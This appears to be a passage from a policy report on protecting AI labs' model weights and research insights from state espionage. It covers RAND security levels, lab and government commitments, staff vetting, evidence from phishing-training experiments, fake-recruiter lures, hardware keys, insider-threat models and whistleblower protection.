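At SL5, the isolated network stops the theft. The infected laptop has no connection to it, and the researcher's stolen credentials are useless from outside. The researcher can work with the weights only in a protected room, on a machine that stays there. The intruder would need a different plan, such as recruiting one of the custodians, who would still need a second person's approval.

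Neither control protects insights as well as it protects weights. The laptop probably holds code, notes and messages about unfinished experiments, which the intruder can copy on the first day. Limits on outgoing data hardly help either. RAND gives another example, a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. A terabyte of weights would take almost three centuries to pass through it, but 400 kilobytes of plain text is about the length of a short novel, so an idea that fits into a few sentences would get out within seconds.

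At ISL3, the damage should stay within the researcher's own compartment. At ISL5, the laptop should hold no protected insights, because staff may work on them only in approved places. But the researcher had talked to the interviewer before the coding test arrived. If the interviewer asked which training methods had failed, no setting on the laptop could have stopped the researcher from answering.

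### What labs and governments have committed to

The RAND reports and the SL5 Standard are not binding. Labs' obligations depend on their own published policies, the EU's code of practice and two American state laws. Labs revise their policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Commitment or law | Insiders | State attackers | Recruitment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) | Most, but not those with access to systems that process the weights | Only broad, untargeted campaigns | Only by leaving out insiders compromised by a state | Mainly the company |
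| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Indirectly, through limits on access | Not tied to a RAND level | No | The company, with outside security audits |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | From SL3 | From SL4 | No | The company |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Yes, with background checks | Only as other attackers the company expects | Social engineering, but not fake jobs | The European Commission's AI Office |
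| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | "Internal" parties | Not named | No | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, to start in January 2027) | Much as in California | Not named | No | A new state office and the attorney general |

Anthropic's 2025 policy was the most explicit about the threat this report covers. Its ASL-3 security standard, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4, covered threats from criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, including by compromising an insider. A foreign service that recruited someone with access to the weights was therefore outside the standard. Anthropic reasoned that models at that level would add little to what such a service could already do. That may be right about the harm from misuse, but it hardly addresses the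 commercial and strategic value of the weights. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic reported that two people had to authorise access to the weights and that it was limiting outgoing data. Both measures would hinder a recruited insider despite the exclusion, but the company did not promise that they would stop one.

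Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the framework calls for defences against a recruited employee only once a model could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI describes its controls more generally, citing measures such as layered defences and minimal access, so an outsider can't tell whether it expects them to withstand an attack by a state.

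The EU code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The code requires a company to state which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop. An earlier draft set RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) as the minimum, but the final text leaves the company more discretion. The code lists email filtering as a defence against social engineering. Filtering might have caught the messages sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024, but it doesn't cover LinkedIn chats or consulting calls.

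The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California's law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties, but the company decides how strong that protection must be. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's weights and nobody was hurt as a result, the lab might therefore have no duty under this provision to tell the state. New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents,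 72 hours.

The two state laws and the EU code's detailed measures focus on model weights. A researcher who describes a training method to a false client may break a contract or trade secret law, but the lab's safety framework probably would not cover the disclosure. This gap is considerable because experts at the RAND workshop considered human intelligence operations the most pressing threat to insights.

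### The case against stricter security

The higher levels are expensive. SL5 needs special buildings, new hardware and people to guard and escort others. It could also make some research impractical, which may be a bigger drawback than the expense. For example, large training runs increasingly use several data centres at once, but Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may rule out training across data centres and ask for better ideas.

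They answer the general complaint about speed by applying the strictest rules to as little as possible. Researchers can still try untested code on the isolated network, as long as it runs in a confined environment outside the Weight Enclaves. On cost, they argue that a lab can choose SL5 later only if it starts on the slow parts now, because a shielded building takes more than a few weeks to build. That is a good argument for planning and some early spending, but it doesn't show that a lab should ever implement SL5.

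Some of the experts RAND consulted believed that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND argues that good software reduces the conflict between security and access, because it lets many people use a model without being able to copy it. This is persuasive for weights, but software can't protect insights in the same way, because a researcher has to understand a method to improve it.

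In the later study, specialists in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while those with an intelligence background mostly considered them essential. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strict measures were costly, but disagreed about whether a particular insight was worth the trouble of protecting. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threat than the effect on researchers' work.

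The most serious objection is the loss of openness. AI research has advanced through publication and conversation, and compartments slow both down. They can also hide problems, because someone who sees only part of a project may not notice that the whole is unsafe. Outside researchers will also learn less about how models are made. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a lab should publish. They argue only that a lab that has decided to protect something should know what protection requires. They also include whistleblower channels at ISL2, which answers part of the worry about secrecy, though staff can use them only if they know enough to see that something is wrong.

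Strict rules may also cause leaks, because researchers who dislike travel limits, publication reviews and a ban on remote work can take what they know to a lab without such rules. If only one lab adopted ISL5, it could lose more insights through resignations than it had been losing to spies. Government support might reduce this problem if it helped several labs adopt the rules at the same time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security. Public money would spread the cost, but it would probably also give the government more influence over who may do the research.

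There is a strong case for protecting model weights at SL3. Its measures would stop the infected laptop in the example, and most researchers could keep working much as before. ISL3 is also reasonable for a lab's most valuable methods, since defence contractors and other sensitive industries already follow similar rules. The case for the top levels depends on how dangerous or valuable future models become. Some insights lose their value within weeks, so restricting someone's travel for a year to protect them makes little sense.

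### Who bears the burden of vetting foreign staff

Vetting burdens some staff more than others. A form modelled on the SF-86 requires staff to list foreign relatives, contacts and travel. An engineer who grew up near the office may have little to enter, while a colleague from Shanghai or Tehran may have pages to fill in and then update at every rescreening. That colleague gives up more privacy and probably waits longer for access, despite having done nothing wrong.

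The lab also has fewer ways than a government to check the answers. It can use only records and sources lawfully open to it, and it may be unable to confirm a job or reach a referee in another country. A government can also compare a name with its own intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting may not be enough for SL5 and that labs may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

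Government vetting could make things harder for foreign staff, because the United States gives security clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens. A rule that required a clearance for access would shut out many of the people who build the models. Without such a rule, American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a lab that rejected everyone whose past was hard to check could face a lawsuit.

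The lab currently makes the decision, but the employee bears most of the consequences if it is wrong. It would be fairer for the lab to take on more of the burden by asking everyone in the same job the same questions, paying for checks abroad, giving reasons for a refusal and letting the person contest it. Where a gap in the record remains, the lab could rely on the two-person rule and closer supervision instead of counting the gap against the applicant.

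Technical controls can reduce the number of custodians who can authorise copies of a model's weights, and so the number of staff who must disclose their family history to keep their jobs. A researcher who uses the model through software that never releases the weights does not need the same vetting as a custodian.

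## What protects staff, and how well it works

Even if a lab gives only a few people access to its weights, a recruiter can still write to everyone else who works there. The standard British advice for employees who might be approached is *Think before you link*, which CPNI condensed into four steps for a poster. Employees should recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to their security manager and remove the contact from their network. Every step depends on the employee noticing that something is wrong, and there is better evidence for measures that don't depend on this.

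### Checking who is making the offer

The best way to check a recruiter's offer is to confirm it through a channel the recruiter did not supply. An engineer contacted by someone claiming to recruit for Meta can look up Meta's switchboard or careers page and ask whether that person works there. Impostors control their own profile, email address and phone number, but seldom the company's. This check would probably have exposed the fake Meta recruiter in the Spanish aerospace case. Alex Engler did something similar when he asked colleagues about an invitation that seemed to come from Lynne Parker.

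The check fails when the whole company is fake, because its staff will confirm whatever the recruiter said. The freelancers who conducted interviews for North Korea would have done this in good faith. A candidate then needs to ask someone with no stake in the deception, such as an investor or customer named on the company's website. Few people will do that after one message, but replying carries little risk, so they only need to check before opening a file, running code or discussing unpublished work.

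Official checklists concentrate on the recruiter's profile. The Five Eyes agencies' warning signs include a photo of an attractive person in a standard business setting, a face that looks too young for a senior job title, a generic consultancy and spelling mistakes. The Security Institute's *SyI Quarterly 7* adds behavioural signs, such as an emphasis on exclusive opportunities and attempts to rush the conversation onto another platform. CPNI warns that a company name and shared contacts prove nothing.

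The behavioural signs will probably stay useful for longer than signs in the profile, which AI can polish, because a recruiter who wants something still has to steer the conversation towards it. Pressure to move quickly is a reason to check an offer, but it doesn't prove the offer is fake, because honest recruiters can be pushy too.

Many people accept contacts without checking them. According to Professional Security, researchers at the University of Portsmouth surveyed 1,000 British professionals who network online and estimated that 16.8 million LinkedIn users may have accepted strangers. About 1.6 million of them worked in sensitive industries. The University of Portsmouth (2022) announced an official app that helps users spot false profiles, but the survey doesn't show whether the app changes this habit.

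### What the training experiments found

Many companies train staff with simulated phishing, which imitates the deceptive emails attackers use to get people to click a link, open a file or enter a password. Anyone who falls for the test sees a page explaining the mistake.

Three large field experiments have tested this method on people doing their normal jobs. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment that researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich ran with a large company whose business includes logistics, finance and IT. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) then investigated which part of the training had any effect. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system.

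| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich, first | 14,733 employees | Eight emails over 15 months; a random half saw a training page after a mistake | More mistakes: 2,730 dangerous actions with training, 2,155 without |
| ETH Zurich, second | 4,554 employees | Three emails over six weeks, and interviews with 25 people | Fewer mistakes, but a simple deterrent worked as well as the lesson |
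| UC San Diego Health | 19,789 employees | One email a month for eight months; four kinds of training and a control group | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower |

The San Diego trial found a real but very small benefit from training. Trained employees were 9.5 per cent less likely to fail a test than those in the control group, who saw only an error page after clicking. The lure made far more difference. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, compared with almost 31 per cent for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of staff failed at least once.

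The effect is weak partly because few people read the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later. They may have been more careful to begin with, although Ho and colleagues found no such improvement among those who finished a static page. The hospital system's compulsory annual course did not seem to help. Employees who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue.

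In the first ETH Zurich experiment, training seems to have made people less careful. Some may have misunderstood the training page. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. In the second experiment, training helped, but mainly by reminding people of the threat. Even the most susceptible employees told interviewers that they already knew most of what the lesson contained. Neither compulsory lessons for these employees nor rewards for reporting made a measurable difference.

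A short warning above a suspicious email worked much better. In the first experiment, employees who saw one took 998 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,994 in a group of similar size that saw no warnings. A more detailed warning was not significantly better. The effect may be smaller in practice because the company put these warnings only on its test emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Email warnings also don't cover approaches made through LinkedIn messages.

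### From one email to weeks of conversation

None of these experiments tested a recruitment lure. The ETH Zurich emails in the first study imitated mass campaigns rather than messages written for one person, and the San Diego trial counted a click as a failure. An employee decides within seconds whether to click, often while busy with something else, whereas a fake recruiter may spend weeks on someone who is interested and paying close attention.

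Training could be more useful against fake recruitment than against phishing. The target has time to read a warning, ask a friend or notice an odd payment, as some of the people who reported fake consultancies to the FBI did. If people fall for phishing mainly because they are distracted, training may help more when they have time to think.

But a long conversation also builds trust, and a recruiter can answer doubts as they arise. By the time people realise what is happening, they have often shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves, according to the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS).

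The participants also differed from lab staff. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would hold at a software company. Engineers may be better at spotting a fake login page, but running unfamiliar code is part of their job.

A direct test would be hard to justify, because a company would have to deceive its employees for weeks about a job they might want. Without one, the experiments are a good reason not to rely on training, but they don't prove that a specific warning about recruiters is worthless. A brief reminder takes little time, and reminders are the part of phishing training best supported by evidence.

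### Binance's simulated recruiters

Binance's drills were closer to the real threat. It ran simulated attacks on its staff every month, including some in which testers posed as recruiters. In September 2026, a real attacker posing as a recruiter still deceived one of its engineers.

The breach shows that monthly practice with the right kind of lure did not protect every employee. The practice may still have helped, but nobody outside Binance knows how many people would have fallen for such an approach without it. Roberts (2026) reports in *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* that the company had flagged earlier attempts to reach its staff on LinkedIn. Practice may have helped someone recognise those attempts, or other defences may have caught them.

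Unlike an ordinary phishing test, a simulated recruiter prompts employees to reveal an interest in leaving, and those who reply may feel that their employer has set a trap for disloyal staff. A company that runs such tests should keep individual results from managers, or employees may learn to hide the next genuine approach.

### Why fewer people with access helps more than better training

One successful attack is little evidence of how good the training is, because the chance of at least one success rises with the number of employees. Suppose each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of falling for a lure over some period. The chance that all *n* employees resist is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

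| People whose access would be useful to the attacker | Chance of at least one success at 1% each | At 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 9.5% |

Training that halved everyone's risk would be excellent, but an attacker targeting 500 people would still almost certainly succeed. Cutting the number of people with useful access from 500 to 20 reduces the attacker's chance of success from 99.3 to 18.2 per cent, without making anyone more careful. To achieve the same with all 500, training would have to cut each person's risk from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. The 9.5 per cent reduction in the San Diego trial would lower the attacker's chance only to 98.9 per cent.

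The example assumes that the other 480 employees are of no use to an attacker. That is false if an intruder can get from any employee's laptop to the machine of one of the 20, which is called lateral movement, because all 500 employees are then useful targets. The Binance attackers made that kind of move, so a lab that limits access also has to separate its machines and internal tools.

Attackers also don't choose people at random. Once only 20 people at a lab are worth deceiving, a capable intelligence service can prepare a separate approach for each of them and try again when one fails. If that raised each person's risk of being deceived to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success would be 64 per cent. This calculation assumes the risks are independent, which they are not, because an employee who reports a recruiter can make colleagues more wary.

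These complications make the exact percentages unreliable, but limiting access still has a large advantage over training. It also limits what an attacker gains from deceiving anyone outside the small group with access. It does less to protect research ideas, which many people may need to know to do their work.

### Keeping strangers' code off work machines

The fake assignment at Binance was so damaging because the engineer opened it on his work computer. A rule that employees use only personal devices for job hunting would suit most of them anyway, since they would rather their employer didn't see their applications.

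Personal devices are safer for the lab only if they can't reach its systems. Google describes a group, UNC6229, that targets remote advertising workers, many of whom look for new work while they have a contract or part-time job. The group can get into an employer's advertising accounts if the victim opens its file on a work computer, or on a personal device with access to those accounts. A lab that lets staff read internal messages on their own laptops runs the same risk.

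A temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, is a convenient way to isolate a stranger's code. A lab could give all its engineers such machines without asking what they use them for. Engineers could then test a collaborator's program or a prospective employer's exercise without having to say which.

Limiting what software a work computer can run protects people who don't follow that advice. It would probably have stopped the tampered Homebrew download at Binance in June.

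The best-known figure in favour of letting computers run only approved programs dates from the early 2010s, when Australia's signals intelligence agency estimated that this and three other measures would have stopped at least 85 per cent of the targeted intrusions it dealt with. The others were prompt updates to applications, prompt updates to operating systems and fewer administrator accounts. The agency was judging its own cases, and the figure doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Since a strict list of approved programs gets in developers' way, a lab can apply it mainly to the computers that control sensitive systems.

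### Sign-in that a fake page can't capture

TA419's fake Microsoft page could capture a login even if the victim used one-time codes, because the attackers could pass the code on to the real site. Hardware security keys and passkeys prevent this. The browser gives the key the site's address, and the key responds only if the user has registered it with that site. The user has no code to type into a lookalike page, so the attackers have nothing to pass on.

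In the summer of 2022, similar text messages led employees of Twilio and Cloudflare to fake login pages. At Twilio, which provides messaging services, the attackers got in and reached customer data. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, three employees also entered their passwords, the mistake that training is supposed to prevent, but the attackers could not log in because the company required hardware keys. This comparison covers only two companies, and they differed in other ways.

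Ho and colleagues also suggest that technical protection may be more worthwhile than more training. Besides hardware keys, they recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct site. If the password doesn't appear, the employee has a warning that the site may be fake, and noticing it takes no skill.

Neither tool helps much once malware is on the computer, because the malware may be able to use an account that is already signed in or copy a stored token.

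### Why people hide a job search, and how to get reports anyway

Fast reporting can limit the damage after someone makes a mistake. The company in the first ETH Zurich experiment added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Employees kept using the button for 15 months, and those who received positive feedback reported more. Automatic sorting left IT staff only about 1.5 emails a day to examine by hand, from more than 21,000 users.

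Admitting a mistake seems harder than reporting a suspicious message. Among employees who fell for a test message and saw no training page, only 6 per cent reported it immediately, though many of the others may not have realised anything was wrong.

Employees have further reasons not to report a job offer. A manager who hears about the interview may pass them over for promotion or give a good project to someone else. At an AI lab, they may also be waiting for valuable shares or depend on their employer for a visa. If they don't report the offer, a malicious coding test could stay on their laptop for weeks.

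Company rules can make this worse. A Binance spokesperson told Fortune that staff whose jobs aren't public-facing are not allowed to have LinkedIn profiles, Roberts reports. The spokesperson would not say whether the job-seeking engineer had broken this rule, or whether either deceived engineer would lose his job. The ban helps by making staff harder to find, but anyone who breaks it can't report a suspicious recruiter they met on LinkedIn without admitting they broke the rule.

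A lab can reduce the fear of reporting by sending reports to a security contact who doesn't tell managers or HR about the person's job search. The contact needs to know what the recruiter asked and what the employee opened, but not whether the employee wants to leave. The lab can also promise not to punish anyone who is deceived and tells the truth about it. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their test results would not affect their employment. Mark Rowe, writing about the British campaign, quotes CPNI's statement that "no one is immune" to such manipulation. That is a better message for employees than saying only careless people fall for it.

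The evidence on punishment is mixed. Lain and colleagues cite research finding that threats do more harm than good, but in their own second experiment a simple deterrent reduced clicks about as well as training. A threat may make people more careful with the next email but less willing to admit a mistake. With a recruitment lure, that reluctance matters more than the added care, because a company can often learn about the approach only from the employee. For example, GE Aviation's engineer was far more useful to the FBI as a cooperative witness than he would have been as a suspect.

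### Briefings for people who join and leave

New employees often announce their job online, so recruiters can find out where they work before the employees have learned what is confidential. NZSIS advises people not to advertise their security clearances. The equivalent for lab staff is to keep their public profiles from showing which sensitive systems they can access. This gives researchers limited protection because their published papers show what they work on, but it may help the engineers who maintain the supporting systems.

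People who are leaving need a different briefing, particularly if the company has dismissed them. *Online Targeting of USG Employees* (2025), from the US counterintelligence centre NCSC, warned current and former government staff about false consultancies and headhunters at a time when many were looking for work. Someone who has just lost a job has more reason to accept a quick consulting fee and no longer has a security team. The lab should explain plainly which subjects remain confidential, with examples, and provide a contact who will still answer after the work account closes. A lab that dismisses people abruptly and reminds them only of their legal obligations is unlikely to get many calls about suspicious offers.

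MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) refers job seekers to *Applicant Beware*, official British guidance on recognising suspicious adverts and the behaviour of scam recruiters. According to Neighbourhood Alert, the guidance also covers when to report a concern and stop the conversation.

It is hard to tell whether campaigns like these prevent recruitment. Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) counted more than 85,000 views from a short run of LinkedIn adverts, but views don't show what people did afterwards. CPNI advises organisations to run their own campaign for 12 weeks and then count the reports received. That is more informative, but a rise could mean either that staff are more alert or that more recruiters are contacting them. The phishing experiments suggest keeping briefings short and repeating them when staff are most likely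 to need them, for instance before a conference or a round of redundancies.

### The critical path to insider harm

An employee who intends to steal from the lab won't report the recruiter. The best-known account of how people reach that point is the critical-path model, which Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015. The path begins with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric condition or risky personal contacts. Stressful events follow, such as debt, divorce or a missed promotion. The person then starts to worry others, perhaps by ignoring security rules or quarrelling with colleagues. Finally, the organisation responds badly. It may ignore the signs or punish the person in a way that deepens the grievance.

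In the model, risk grows as these factors accumulate, and no single factor is a sign of a future spy. Most people who have some of these factors never harm their employer.

Aldrich Ames fits the model well. He had debts, and colleagues at the CIA knew about his heavy drinking years before his arrest. Linwei Ding fits the model's later parts, because he moved confidential files and Google at first accepted his explanation. The Binance engineer fits it poorly, since he never meant to harm the company. He wanted a new job, which is too common to count as a warning sign.

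Shaw and Sellers drew on research into known insiders, which can show what offenders had in common but not how many harmless employees had the same problems. This matters because offenders are rare. Suppose 2 of a lab's 5,000 employees are planning a theft. A screening method that caught both but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else would produce about 252 suspects, 250 of them innocent, and real screening is probably less accurate.

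The model is therefore more useful for helping people than for ranking them. A lab can't change an employee's past and can do only a little about a divorce, but it can offer confidential help with debt or illness, deal with complaints fairly and investigate unusual copying properly the first time. If it holds a psychiatric condition against someone, employees will avoid asking for help, and the lab will learn less about the problems it is worried about.

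### Monitoring, privacy and whistleblowers

A lab needs some monitoring to notice worrying behaviour. Records of who copied which confidential files, like those that eventually exposed Ding, reveal little about an employee's private life. Reading personal messages or tracking visits to job-search sites is far more intrusive, and would mostly identify people who are unhappy or looking for work, few of whom are planning a theft.

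Heavy monitoring can also backfire. *Stripped of Agency*, by Chase Thiel and colleagues, found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The research concerned ordinary workplace misconduct, not espionage, so it is only indirect evidence for AI labs. Labs also depend on staff to volunteer information, and people who feel watched by the security team have less reason to confide in it.

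Whistleblowers make monitoring harder to design because an engineer who collects documents about a safety problem for a regulator can leave the same records as a thief. US trade secret law lets people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious AI risks and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Neither law helps much if a monitoring alert sends the whistleblower's name to the manager whose conduct is in question.

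OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking a document. He said the document contained nothing sensitive and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but a colleague who heard about it might well hesitate to criticise the lab's security.

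A lab can still closely monitor access to its weights and confidential code. It can have someone outside the employee's chain of command review alerts, limit how long it keeps the records, and avoid searching them for contact with lawyers, regulators or journalists. The lab should tell staff in advance what it records, because monitoring they don't know about won't deter them.

Good whistleblowing channels also protect against the false allies that RAND warned about. Someone with a serious concern and nobody to tell at work may turn to a sympathetic stranger who claims to be a journalist or campaigner. If the lab publishes contact details for regulators and independent lawyers, staff have a safer place to go and can check who they are dealing with.

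### Researchers without a security team

Academics and independent safety researchers can also use the most effective measures. Hardware keys cost much less than a laptop, and many email services accept them or free passkeys. A researcher can open strangers' files on a second, cheap computer or in a temporary virtual machine, without having to decide whether the sender is honest.

Colleagues can do part of a security team's job, as they did for Engler. A small group of researchers can agree to check unusual invitations for one another and not to make fun of false alarms. A university's IT department or a funder may be able to help after a suspicious download, so it helps to find the right contact beforehand. In the United States a researcher can report a suspected foreign approach to the FBI, and in Britain official guidance explains how to report a malicious profile.

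Researchers who do paid consulting need to decide in advance what they won't discuss. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model can list the results the lab has made public and discuss only those, however friendly the client is. If a question falls outside the list, the researcher can ask the lab before answering. Deleting confidential files when a project ends, if the agreement with the lab allows it, also prevents an intruder from copying them later.

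The labs should help protect outside evaluators, because evaluators often hold the labs' information. A lab that gives a researcher early access could also lend them a secured laptop and let them use its confidential reporting line. This would cost little compared with the lab's own security, and it would protect people who may be easier for an attacker to reach than the lab's employees.
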